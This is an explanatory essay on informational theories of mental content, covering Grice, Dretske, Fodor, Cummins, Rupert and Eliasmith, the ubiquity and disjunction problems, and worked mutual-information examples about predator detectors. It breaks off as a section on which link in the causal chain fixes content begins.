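# Informational theories of mental content and Grush's use-based account of representation

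## What must a theory of mental content explain?

Mental content is what a thought, belief, desire or perception is about and how it represents that thing. For example, the belief that the sun is bright has the content that the sun is bright. A theory of mental content tries to explain how a brain state can have content, given that brains consist of ordinary matter and that stones and rivers are not about anything. One influential family of theories, informational semantics, holds that a mental state means what it reliably co-varies with, so a state that co-varies with the presence of dogs by law rather than by accident means *dog*. The philosopher Rick Grush instead holds that a thing is a representation because some system uses it to stand for something else.

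### A fox taken for a dog

A woman crossing a field at dusk sees a fox by the far hedge and thinks that there is a dog over there. Foxes seen at odd angles, or at a distance in poor light, are a stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. The case is ordinary, and a theory that cannot describe it is unlikely to handle harder ones.

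A physical state of the woman's brain, perhaps a pattern of firing in a group of neurons, does the representing. Philosophers call this state the vehicle. The thought's content is that a dog is over there, and this content determines how the world would have to be for the thought to be accurate. She is using the thought to deal with a particular animal, the one by the hedge. That animal is her target, a term from Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996).

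It is easy to confuse a representation's vehicle with its content. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, illustrates the difference with a marble bust of Julius Caesar and the name "Julius Caesar". Both represent the same man, but only the marble has his shape. Features of the content are therefore a poor guide to features of the vehicle. A person who finds that her mental image of her mother looks just like her mother has learned what the image represents, but, as Ryder points out, it is doubtful that she has learned anything about the neural state that carries it.

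Cummins explains the idea of a target with a chess program. The program is looking a few moves ahead and needs a description of the board as it would stand after a certain series of king moves. It instead builds a description of a different board, on which the game is a stalemate, so it concludes that the series leads to stalemate and rejects the move it was considering. The description is accurate for a stalemated board, but the program has applied it to the wrong board. "Error lives in the gap between target and content," Cummins writes. The woman's thought is a misrepresentation of this kind, because its content is that a dog is there and its target is a fox.

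A representation can have a target without anyone consciously aiming at it. If part of the visual system has the job of representing the layout of the scene in front of the eyes, then the current layout is its target, whether or not the system represents it correctly. But different things must determine the target and the content. If the animal by the hedge alone determined the content of the woman's thought, she would be thinking that there is a fox over there, and her thought would be true.

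Most theorists agree that a theory of mental content must meet several demands, including explaining how error is possible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on mental representation lists three others. First, representation runs one way, so a thought can represent a dog without the dog representing the thought. Second, people can think about things that do not exist, such as tree spirits. Third, a state can represent something in the world rather than the nearest link in the causal chain that leads to the state. For example, many neuroscientists want to say that activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, represents the yellow of a taxi, and they would be disappointed by a theory on which it represents only activity in an earlier visual area.

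### Two senses of "mean"

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) uses a few simple tests to distinguish two relations that the verb "mean" covers. A doctor who says "those spots mean measles" cannot add that the patient doesn't have measles, because if he doesn't, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but a passenger can accept this and still say that the conductor has made a mistake and the bus is half empty. It also follows from what the rings mean that somebody meant something by them, or at least should have, whereas nobody means anything by measles spots.

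Grice distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. Smoke in a forest means fire in the natural sense only if there was a fire, so it cannot mean fire falsely. Sentences have non-natural meaning, which they keep even when they are false.

The woman's thought is false, so its content must be non-natural. Her neural state may well have natural meaning too. An investigator who knew enough about her eyes, the light and the local wildlife could perhaps work out from the pattern of firing that a fox had been standing by the hedge. The same neural state would then naturally mean *fox* while carrying a thought with the content *dog*.

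Informational semantics tries to explain non-natural meaning in terms of natural meaning. Grice said his distinction did not rule this out, but he was unimpressed by C. L. Stevenson's causal theory of signs. People tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and others who see the coat tend to conclude that the wearer is going to one, but the coat does not mean this in the way the bell does. The example shows that a dependable connection may not be enough for non-natural meaning, even when people can exploit it. It does not refute a theory of mental content, because Grice was writing about communication, not neurons.

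### Where meaning starts

Some things have derived meaning, which people give them. Three rings of the bell on a bus mean that the bus is full because people have arranged for them to mean that, and the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction get their meanings in the same way. Thoughts do not seem to work like that, since people could think about dogs without first agreeing on what their thoughts would mean. Cummins (1989) quotes an argument from John Haugeland as an expression of a widespread view. Haugeland argues that the word "horse" means a kind of animal only because English speakers mean that by it, and that if the meanings of thoughts came from the same source, they would derive from the meanings of thoughts. On this view, some meaning must be underived, and some writers call it "original" or "intrinsic". Cummins notes that one can also hold that mental and non-mental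 representation are basically the same, so that thoughts get no special priority.

Adams and Aizawa mention several obstacles to the view that thoughts get their content from language. Minds appear to have evolved before systems of communication, human infants seem to have sophisticated mental representations before they can speak, and some animals that think may not have a social life rich enough to give their thoughts meaning.

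On Grice's theory of non-natural meaning, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in her audience through their recognition of that intention. This may be a good account of bells and sentences, but it cannot be the whole account of thoughts, because an intention is already a state with content. Applying the theory to parts of the mind does not help. Cummins observes that people do not use their mental representations to tell anybody anything, so parts of the mind would have to do the communicating, and there is no reason to think that those parts have beliefs and intentions of their own. The objection applies to any theory on which a representation means what its user intends by it. A use-based theory such as Grush's therefore needs a notion of use that does not depend on intending.

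Tree rings mean the age of the tree naturally, without anyone arranging it. The symbols of formal logic have non-natural, derived meaning. Thoughts combine the two distinctions awkwardly. As Adams and Aizawa note in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, their meaning typically counts as both non-natural and underived, because thoughts can be false and nobody gave them their meaning.

### Explaining content without presupposing it

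Most theories in this debate try to naturalise content. According to Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, this requires at least completing a formula of the form "*R* represents *S* if and only if *C*", where the condition *C* contains no semantic or intentional words. Semantic words include "means", "refers" and "true". Intentional words, in the philosopher's sense, include "believes", "wants" and "intends", which describe states that are about something. *C* may mention causes, laws, probabilities and physical structures. An account fails this requirement if it says that the woman's brain state represents a dog because it is about a dog, or because she takes it for a sign of a dog.

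Philosophers give different reasons for the ban. Fodor worries that unless somebody can supply such a condition, meaning may turn out to have no place among the things that science describes. Cummins says this troubles him less, since he cannot do without numbers and sets, which are not obviously physical either. His reason is that cognitive science uses representations to explain how creatures think, plan and reason. If a theorist then explains representation in terms of belief, and belief in terms of rationality, the explanation is circular, because rationality was one of the things that representations were meant to explain. Cummins's reason seems stronger, as it holds even for someone with no firm views about what the world ultimately contains.

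### What makes it a representation, and what makes it mean *dog*?

We still need to separate two questions about the woman's neural state. Light from the fox set off a long series of events in her eyes and brain that ended, let us suppose, with her calling out to a friend. Most of those events were only links in a causal chain. The status question is why this one pattern of firing counts as a representation when the opening of a single ion channel in one of the same cells does not. The content question is why the pattern, given that it is a representation, represents a dog rather than a fox, a brown shape, or an image on the retina. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the content question with place cells, neurons that many researchers take to represent places but nobody takes to represent days of the week.

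Some theorists, including Nicholas Shea, think that the two questions need a joint answer. Many others treat them as fairly independent, and an answer to one certainly need not contain an answer to the other. In Ryder's example, a city dweller who hates buildings and loves the sky trims his hedge so that it exactly blocks out the downtown skyline. The top of the hedge now matches the skyline tower for tower, so if the hedge represented anything, it would be fairly clear what. Yet it is far from obvious that the hedge represents the buildings. If somebody uses the hedge to choose the tallest skyscraper to visit, it begins to look like a map.

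Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, argues that the notion of representation becomes empty if it covers any inner state that responds dependably to some input. A theory of a mental capacity that made no use of representations would presumably still describe a mechanism whose inner states respond to particular inputs, and by this standard those states would be representations of the inputs. A non-representational theory of the mind would then be close to inconceivable, and "representation" would mean little more than "inner cause". Ramsey thinks research should be able to show that the claim that minds work by representing is false, if it is false.

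Informational theories have mostly addressed the content question. Critics complain that they leave the status question open, because a state's carrying information about dogs does not explain what makes it function as a representation. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, offers a positive account to solve this "job-description" problem for informational theories, so they may be able to answer the status question too. Grush's definition addresses status first. Since the two approaches start from different questions, they are not simply rivals, and an objection that refutes an answer about status may not refute an answer about content.

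### From resemblance to causes

The oldest answer to the content question is that a representation resembles what it represents, as a portrait resembles its sitter. This seems obvious, but it fails in several ways. Resemblance is symmetric, so the sitter resembles the portrait as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, yet the sitter does not represent the portrait. It is also hard to explain through resemblance how a representation can be of one particular individual. As Fodor says, the concept *this tiger* applies to only one tiger, even if others look exactly like it.

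Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern debate, illustrated what makes a representation about one individual rather than another with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, so resemblance cannot be what makes it a photograph of Judy. It could even look little like either twin and still be of Judy. It seems to be of Judy because she, and not her sister, played the right part in producing it.

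The resemblance theory is even harder to apply to brains, since nothing red and round appears in a person's head when she looks at a red ball. One can reply that a cartoon cat represents a cat without being furry. But the cartoon looks like a cat *to us*, and Cummins points out that a resemblance which exists only for an observer presupposes the mental content the theory was meant to explain. He adds that an image of a dog is always more like some dogs than others, whereas the thought *dog* covers them all equally. The theory also has trouble explaining error. If a picture has to resemble its object, a sufficiently bad picture is not a picture of that object at all, and astronomers who were badly wrong about the motions of the planets would not have been thinking about the planets.

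These objections count against plain likeness, the sharing of properties such as colour and shape. They count less against structural likeness, in which the parts of a vehicle are related to one another as the parts of its target are, just as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. Schulte (2023), in *Mental Content*, includes structural theories among today's principal accounts.

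In the 1970s and 1980s, however, several philosophers concluded from the failure of resemblance that they should look to causes. Fodor lists the advantages of causation: it belongs to the natural order if anything does, it is not symmetric, and it holds between particular things, so if this tiger left these tracks, its double did not. Stampe's work led to the theories of Fred Dretske, who replaced bare causation with information, and of Fodor himself.

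A theory of mental content must explain error, as when a woman sees a fox by the hedge and thinks it is a dog. In the crudest causal theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents as a toy that nobody has ever held, a representation's content is whatever causes it. Suppose that a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb both produce the same state in an observer. Under this theory, the state means that the wall is either red or white and lit by a red bulb, which is true in both cases. The woman's thought would likewise mean that there is a dog or a fox over there, so she would be right. Fodor traces the problem to the nature of causes. A picture can resemble a unicorn, but only what actually exists or happens can cause anything, so if a thought is true whenever its cause is real, it is always true. A causal theorist therefore needs a principle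 by which dogs help to fix what the thought means and foxes, which also cause it, do not, and must state that principle without using the word "means".

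## How does informational semantics get content from co-variation?

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to explain thought in terms of information that exists whether or not anybody interprets it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in a wood even if nobody reads them. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, Dretske (1983) called such information the raw material from which minds were made. His theory starts with gauges and telephone bells and builds up to beliefs in several steps.

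### When does a signal carry information?

Dretske began with communication theory, the mathematical theory Claude Shannon published in 1948 for engineers who send messages over noisy lines. Shannon measured amounts of information in bits, where one bit is the amount gained by learning which of two equally likely things has happened. Learning the result of a fair die throw provides log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, because it leaves one possibility out of six. Engineers mostly need averages over all the messages a line might carry, but Dretske wanted to know what a single message is about. The news that someone's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married have no average content, even though the amounts of information in them can be averaged.

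So he used Shannon's conditional probabilities to define what a signal is about. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *s* is something at the source, *F* is a property, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of this, given the pointer's position, is 1. The probability given *k* alone must be less than 1, so a signal cannot inform a receiver of what she already knows. Because receivers differ in what they know, one signal can carry different information to different people. If a chess player knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares, and learns that it is not on the first, she gets the information that it is on the second. A spectator who doesn't know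 that those are the only two possibilities does not.

By this definition, no signal carries false information. If the probability that there is petrol in the tank is 1, there is petrol in the tank. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Information is therefore much like Grice's natural meaning, and the account does not yet allow for errors such as a woman mistaking a fox for a dog. A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a parallelogram and that it is not a circle, but a child can think that something is a square without thinking anything about parallelograms.

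### Why Dretske requires certainty

Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough for a signal to carry information. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that a bird is a duck and 0.91 probable that it is male, but only 0.83 probable that it is a male duck. The signal would then carry the information that the bird is a duck and the information that it is male, but not the information that it is a male duck, which Dretske finds unacceptable.

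He also holds what he calls the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, if a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries the information that someone is pressing the button. If the threshold were below 1, each link in a chain could meet it even though the chain as a whole did not. The principle matters for a theory of mind because things outside the head affect beliefs only through a long series of intermediate states.

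Dretske's remaining argument appeals to knowledge. If somebody draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag. He asks why anyone should say that you have the information that it is red. This argument depends on the assumption that having the information should be enough for knowing.

One objection is that hardly any signal meets this standard. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, so perhaps its reading never makes a voltage certain. Dretske replies that people who measure information always treat some conditions as fixed, which he calls channel conditions, and the state of the spring is one of them. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty without counting the air molecules. The reply seems fair for bizarre possibilities, but less so for common ones. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference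 Maker*, gives the example of children who ring a doorbell and run away. Where children do this, a ringing bell does not guarantee a visitor at the door, and it would be odd to treat the absence of such pranks as a channel condition.

### Laws and coincidences

A correlation can be perfect and still be accidental. Suppose Ann happens to dial Bob's number exactly when Carl dials Dora's. Dora's phone then rings whenever Ann is dialling, but Dretske denies that the ringing carries any information about Ann. Similarly, if two rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one of them carries information only about that room. Its reading would have been different if its own room had been colder, but a change in the other room would have made no difference. Co-variation that holds by law is called nomic, and unlike accidental co-variation, it extends to cases that never arose.

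Dretske says that the coincidence between the phones leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is hard to accept if probabilities are just frequencies, because Dora's phone has never rung without Ann dialling, which makes the frequency 1. Dretske must mean that a signal makes something certain only when a law guarantees it. Scarantino points out that Dretske says roughly this elsewhere in the 1981 book, where he explains a conditional probability of 1 as a lawful regularity that rules out the signal when *s* is not *F*. Taken strictly, this makes the test even harder to pass, since it is not a law of nature that only deer leave tracks of a certain shape. By 1988 Dretske still required a perfect correlation and some explanation of why it persists, but the explanation no longer had to be lawful.

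Requiring a law does make information a little more like thought. Suppose that all the spheres somebody meets happen to be plastic. A state of her brain could depend on a thing's being spherical without depending on its being plastic, and would then carry information about its shape but not its material. Similarly, she could believe that something is spherical without believing that it is plastic. But people can have one belief without the other even when a law connects the two properties. Since all water contains oxygen, every signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Yet people thought about water for thousands of years before anyone had heard of oxygen.

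### From information to belief

Dretske next picks out one piece of information from the many that a signal carries. To do this, he gives the words "analog" and "digital" a special sense in the book's chapter *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske 1981). A signal carries the information that *s* is *F* in digital form if it carries no more specific information about *s*, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries the information that there is coffee in the cup digitally. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because the photograph also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like.

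To show why the difference matters, Dretske describes a device that tells learner drivers when to change gear. A speedometer registers any of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, so it carries about 6.6 bits. It feeds a converter that sounds one of four tones, the third of which covers speeds from 25 to 49. That tone gives the driver only 2 bits, because it narrows 100 possible speeds to 25. But the device now treats 32 and 43 miles per hour as the same, and Dretske thinks no system can classify anything without discarding information in this way.

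He takes perception to be like the speedometer and belief to be like the tones. A child with sharp eyes may get more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does. She can learn that it is a daffodil without a closer look, but she needs a state that responds to its being a daffodil and ignores its exact size, colour and position.

Belief also requires the possibility of error, which Dretske explains through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting her mistakes, until a structure in her brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. Dretske admits that how this happens is, to him, a miracle. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a new instance of the same structure. This instance doesn't carry the information that there is a bird, because there isn't one. Its content is still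 *bird*, because structures of its type developed to carry that information.

The woman who sees a fox at dusk can make the same kind of mistake. If she learned to recognise dogs in good light, with somebody to correct her, the state that the fox triggers belongs to a type that developed to carry information about dogs. Its content is that a dog is there, which is false. Only the co-variation that held during learning fixes the content, so later instances can be false. Critics doubt that anyone can say when learning ends, or what was learned, without relying on the teacher's intentions. Dretske later put more weight on the functions that states acquire.

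Learning also helps distinguish a concept of water from a concept of oxygen, even though every sample from which a child learns to recognise water contains oxygen. Dretske suggests testing her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she does not respond to them as she does to water, she was never sensitive to oxygen as such. The test works because oxygen can be found without water, so it would not help with two properties that always occur together by law.

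### Fodor's simplest version

Jerry Fodor's simplest causal theory uses neither learning nor digital coding. According to the reading notes *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), the theory is that a symbol expresses a property if, by natural law, all instances of the property, and only those, cause the symbol to occur. Fodor believes that people think in an inner language, so these symbols are in the brain. A symbol in this language means *dog* if, by natural law, dogs and nothing else cause it.

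Fodor's first approximation was that a symbol means "dog" if all dogs, and only dogs, cause it. Both conditions are problematic, because most dogs never cause anybody to think anything, and foxes sometimes cause people to think about dogs. His best-known repair, asymmetric dependence, adds that foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do.

Dretske's theory is based on probability and Fodor's on laws between properties, so a signal can satisfy one theory but not the other. Dretske requires the signal to guarantee the condition, but not the reverse. If a burglar alarm misses nine burglars out of ten but never goes off without one, it still carries the information that there is a burglar whenever it sounds. It fails Fodor's simple test because not all burglars set it off.

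A law can relate two properties even when nothing has one of them. Bunyips, creatures of Australian folklore, do not exist, so no signal has ever carried the information that one is present, and on Dretske's account nobody could have learned the concept by being shown some. Fodor's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes it, is that bunyips would cause the symbol if there were any. This partly explains how people can think about things that do not exist. But presumably bunyips would cause the symbol only because people have beliefs about what they look like, and then it may seem that those beliefs give the symbol its meaning.

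The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains that Fodor thinks knowing what dogs look like and that they bark helps keep a person's symbol connected to dogs, but is not part of what the symbol means. Someone with quite different knowledge could have a symbol with the same content, provided it had the same lawful connection to the property of being a dog. Fodor calls this view informational atomism, because each simple concept gets its content separately from the others.

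### Why later theorists measured degrees

Critics attacked Dretske's requirement of certainty almost at once. In *Probability and information*, a reply published with Dretske's summary, Suppes pointed out that no Geiger counter is perfectly efficient. In any complicated experiment, the counter sometimes clicks when no particle has arrived and sometimes misses one that has. By Dretske's definition, its clicks would not carry the information that a particle had arrived, but Suppes thought it absurd to conclude that such an experiment conveys no information.

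Suppes was also unimpressed by the arguments for certainty. A conclusion becomes less secure as it depends on more uncertain premises, so he saw nothing wrong with the case of the male duck. He objected to the xerox principle because real copying introduces errors and people expect information to decay as it passes along a chain. He seems right, since nervous systems are noisy and a theory of content that applied only to perfect signals would explain little about them.

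A natural alternative is mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is the state of the source and *R* is the state of the receiver, then

I(*S*; *R*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *R*).

H(*S*) is the entropy of *S*, or the average uncertainty about the source before any signal arrives. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each possible state by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds the results and reverses the sign. H(*S* | *R*) is the average uncertainty about the source that remains once the receiver's state is known.

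Suppose that an animal has a neuron that serves as a predator detector. Predators are present half the time. The neuron fires on 90% of the occasions when there is a predator and on 10% of the occasions when there is none. In 100 typical occasions, it fires 45 times with a predator there and 5 times without one, so the probability of a predator, given that it fires, is 45/50, or 0.9. When it is silent, the probability that there is no predator is also 0.9. The calculation is then:

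- uncertainty beforehand: H(*S*) = 1 bit
- uncertainty afterwards: H(*S* | *R*) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits
- mutual information: I(*S*; *R*) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The detector removes about half of the uncertainty about whether a predator is present, which could easily save the animal's life. But in Dretske's sense, its firing does not carry the information that a predator is present, because the probability of a predator when it fires is 0.9, and Dretske requires a probability of 1.

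If a second neuron copies the first with the same error rates, the probability of a predator when the second fires is 0.82, and the mutual information falls to about 0.32 bits. This is the decay that Suppes described, and it is not paradoxical.

A detector can also pass Dretske's test and have low mutual information with what it detects, so mutual information is not just a more lenient version of the test. Suppose a detector fires on only 10% of the occasions when there is a predator and never fires otherwise. It passes Dretske's test every time it fires, but its mutual information with predators is only about 0.05 bits, a tenth of the other detector's. Mutual information measures how informative all of a detector's signals are on average, including silence, whereas Dretske's test concerns only what a single signal guarantees.

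Scarantino therefore also measures individual signals. When the first detector fires, the probability of a predator rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and he measures the change as log₂ (0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. He argues that a full description of the information a signal carries needs both the change and the final probability. If predators were present on only one occasion in a hundred, the same detector's firing would raise the probability of a predator from 1% to about 8%. This is a large change, but there would still probably be no predator. If such signals carry information, then receiving information no longer amounts to knowing something, contrary to what Dretske wanted.

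An amount of information does not determine a content, since 0.53 bits could be about anything. In 2000, Chris Eliasmith proposed a way to get content from amounts of information, which he restated in *Neurosemantics and Categories* (Eliasmith, 2005). On this proposal, a group of neurons represents, roughly, whichever cause of its activity has the highest mutual information with that activity across all stimulus conditions. Neither the cause nor the activity has to make the other certain. Marius Usher's statistical theory of 2001 also relies on mutual information.

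Eliasmith has to add two restrictions. The first is that what is represented must be a cause of what represents it. This excludes accidental statistical dependencies, such as the one between the clock on Ottawa's Peace Tower striking twelve and his going to lunch in Montreal. It also supplies a direction, which mutual information lacks, since the detector and predators carry 0.53 bits about each other. Fodor had made a similar objection to theories on which a thing represents whatever one can learn from it. One can learn about a barometer from the weather, so on those theories the weather would represent the barometer. The second restriction is that the cause must lie outside the nervous system. Otherwise the best match for most neurons would be the neurons that feed into them, and brains would represent only themselves.

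Unlike Dretske, Eliasmith can describe the woman's mistake without appealing to a learning period. Tonight, her neurons' activity depends most on a fox, so the fox is what she is representing. The properties she ascribes to it depend on what the same neurons' activity best matches across all conditions, which is dogs. She therefore represents the fox as a dog. This is close to Cummins's idea that error is a mismatch between target and content, but the result now depends on which conditions and candidate causes are included in the comparison.

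### What the theory gets right

Fodor's simple theory plainly meets the naturalist's demand for an account of content without semantic or intentional words. Dretske's definition mentions what the receiver knows (*k*), so it meets the demand only if he can remove *k*. He thought that applying the definition repeatedly would do this, but according to Scarantino nobody has worked out the details.

The approach also fits how scientists study sensory neurons. Wallis's online introduction to causal theories cites David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from cells in the visual cortex to find which features of a scene made each cell respond. A statistical theory makes this search more systematic. Eliasmith suggests that a researcher who thinks some neurons represent dogs can measure how strongly their activity depends on dogs and on other things, and may find that they represent something else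 better. He adds that finding the stimulus that makes a neuron fire is not enough, because the rest of the brain must also be able to extract the information.

The evidence from vision is strongest for simple features such as edges. It is less clear how a neural state could co-vary with electrons or justice, which have no characteristic look. Wallis reports Cummins's argument that even a state that co-varies with cats does so only because the thinker already knows a good deal about cats. If that knowledge has content, then not all content can come from co-variation. Fodor replies that the knowledge only maintains the connection. He may be right about what the content is, but he still has to explain how the connection could arise without other contentful states.

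Finally, the theory explains how thoughts can be about the world and not just about other thoughts. If a concept got its content from the thinker's beliefs, people with very different beliefs would have trouble thinking about the same thing. Aristotle believed that the stars were fairly close and went round the Earth on glassy spheres. Fodor thinks Aristotle was still thinking about the stars, even though he was wrong about them. An informational theorist can explain this by saying that his thoughts responded to the stars.

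## Why is carrying information too common to be representing?

Many things besides thoughts carry information about the world. Grush's example is a mug of coffee, whose outer surface carries information about the room's temperature and the amount of coffee in the mug because its own temperature depends on both. If carrying information were enough for representing, the surface would represent the room, the coffee and everything else that affects its temperature. NeuWrite West's *What does it mean to represent?*, which recounts the example from a chapter Grush published in 2001, adds that the brain's capacity to represent would then be nothing special. Grush wanted to know how a brain, which computes, differs from the solar system, which doesn't compute even though people can compute its motions. According to *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge*, many neuroscientists would answer that only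 the brain computes with representations. That answer fails if planets represent whatever they carry information about.

Here is the ubiquity problem as an argument:

1. A state represents whatever it carries information about.
2. A state carries information about whatever it co-varies with by law.
3. Nearly every physical state co-varies by law with a great many others.
4. So nearly every physical state represents a great many things.
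5. But most physical states represent nothing, and those that do represent something have far narrower contents.
6. So premise 1 is false.

Dretske never accepted premise 1, because he thought a state must also have developed to carry its information. The argument therefore counts against the view that co-variation alone is enough for representation, not against his whole theory.

If carrying information were enough for representing, too many things would represent, including mugs and puddles as well as thoughts, and each of them would represent too much. Grush's example, as NeuWrite West reports it, is the pressure-sensitive cells in the feet of many mammals, which fire more the heavier the animal is. An animal weighs more after a large meal, so the cells also carry information about how much it has eaten recently. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* (Artiga and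 Sebastián, 2020) gives a longer list for the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Activity in these cells makes it more probable that photons are striking the retina, but also that the sun is out, the person is awake and the shops are open.

Answering one complaint does not answer the other. If a theorist stipulates that only neurons can represent, the mug no longer counts as representing anything, but the cells in the foot still carry information about lunch. If she stipulates that each state represents only the thing it co-varies with best, the cells may end up with a single content, but the mug may too.

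Dretske tried to reduce this excess of content by allowing only a signal's most specific information to be its content. His rule excludes any information that comes with other information, as the information that the button is pressed comes with the information that the doorbell is ringing. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, points out that the rule fails when two properties always occur together. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, and vice versa. Information about each comes with information about the other, so the rule excludes both, and no signal can mean *rabbit*.

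A defender of premise 1 could deny premise 5 and accept that mugs represent. Most people find this absurd, but intuition is weak evidence here. A better reason to resist is Ramsey's worry that if every dependable effect were a representation, calling something a representation would explain nothing.

### How far information spreads

Consider again a neuron that is right 90% of the time about whether a predator is near, where predators are near half the time. It carries 0.53 bits about them. Suppose that a second neuron copies the first with 90% reliability, a third copies the second, and so on. Guessing would be right half the time, so the first neuron's lead over guessing is 0.40. Each copy matches the state before it 90% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time, which preserves 80% of the lead. After *n* links, the probability that a state matches the facts about the predator is

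½ + ½(0.8)ⁿ.

| Links from the predator | Probability of a match | Bits about the predator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.008 |

The amount of information never quite reaches zero, though by the tenth link it is too small to be of much use to any animal. The calculation also applies to links that aren't neurons, such as a hormone level, the animal's heart rate or the depth of its footprints.

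Effects of a common cause can also carry information about each other. Suppose two animals that never meet have detectors of this kind and are near the same predator. If their errors are independent, the detectors agree 82% of the time, so each carries 0.32 bits about the other. Eliasmith's requirement of a causal link would exclude this case but not the footprints.

A minimum number of bits would not separate neurons from mugs, because a mug can carry about as much information as a neuron. Suppose, for simplicity, that a mug is still hot after twenty minutes if and only if it was full and the room was warm, and that each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The uncertainty about whether the mug is still hot is then 0.81 bits, and learning whether the room was warm reduces it to 0.5 on average. The mug's state therefore carries 0.31 bits about the room, and the same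 amount about whether the mug was full of coffee. The second neuron carries almost exactly as much about the predator.

Dretske's demand for certainty leaves information about as common as before, and makes it look much less like the content of a thought. None of the states in the chain makes a predator certain, but a signal that doesn't guarantee one thing still guarantees something vaguer. In Rupert's example, a person sometimes mistakes horses for cows, so her state carries the information that there is a cow, a horse or whatever else can set it off. Similarly, a mug at 40°C guarantees that the room, the coffee and the time since pouring are in one of the combinations that produce that temperature.

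### Dog, or dog-or-fox?

The cow that might be a horse raises a different difficulty, which Fodor made famous as the disjunction problem. If a woman mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk, an informational theory has to explain why her brain state means *dog*, which makes her wrong, rather than *dog or fox*, which would make her right. This is separate from the ubiquity problem, which arises because so many things carry information about so much else, since it would remain even if her brain were the only thing that carried information.

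Choosing the most reliable correlation gives the state the wrong content. Suppose that dogs cause 80 out of 100 occurrences of the state, foxes cause 15 and other things cause 5. Given the state, the probability of a dog is 0.80, but the probability of a dog or a fox is 0.95. Adding an alternative can never lower this probability. A theorist who relies on co-variation alone and looks for the most reliable correlation will therefore keep adding causes until every cause is included and the woman cannot be wrong.

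Accepting a weaker correlation makes some errors possible. If a probability of 0.8 were enough, the woman's state could mean *dog* and her thought about the fox could be false. But a contribution to Minds Online objects that any figure below 1 would seem arbitrary. A high figure would also exclude useful alarms. Where predators are rare, most of the detector's firings are false alarms, so the correlation is weak. Yet a firing can be false only if it means that a predator is there.

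Some newer theories replace the threshold with a comparison. Rupert's Best Test theory of 1999 covers only symbols for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. On this theory, a symbol means whichever kind triggers it at the highest rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which kind A triggers a symbol on four of six encounters, kind B on all three and kind C on one of four. The symbol means B, even though A has triggered it more often in total. Similarly, the woman's state means dogs rather than foxes, because foxes trigger it only when she sees them badly.

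This is an improvement, but the right candidate does not always win. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Artiga and Sebastián imagine that each kind of insect triggers the same state in a predator's brain on 60% of encounters, and that 60% of the insects are droneflies. Neither kind wins, and droneflies cause most occurrences of the state. If the bees then evolved to look slightly different and triggered the state less often, the droneflies would win outright. Yet the predator's behaviour makes sense only if the state means *bee* or *dangerous insect*, since the predator has no reason to avoid a harmless meal. Rupert seems willing to accept the odd result in a similar case, but he then needs another explanation of the behaviour.

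A symbol can also be caused by a question. A small child may have heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" far more often than she has met a pig, and the question may make her think of pigs more reliably than pigs do. On the Best Test theory, her symbol would then mean the question. This is not a case of error, because she has not mistaken the question for a pig. Fodor uses "robustness" to mean that a symbol keeps its meaning although many different things cause it. Manfredi and Summerfield, in *Robustness without asymmetry* (1992), agree with him that a complete solution to the problem of error would still not explain robustness. Hilary Putnam, discussing Fodor in his Gifford Lectures, notes that pictures, statues and meows can all cause somebody to use the word "cat", and asks which of these causal connections fixes what the word refers to.

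### Which link in the chain?

When a woman sees a dog, the state that carries her thought co-varies with every link in the causal chain from the dog to her brain. An informational theory therefore has to explain why the state means *dog* and not *retinal image of a dog*.

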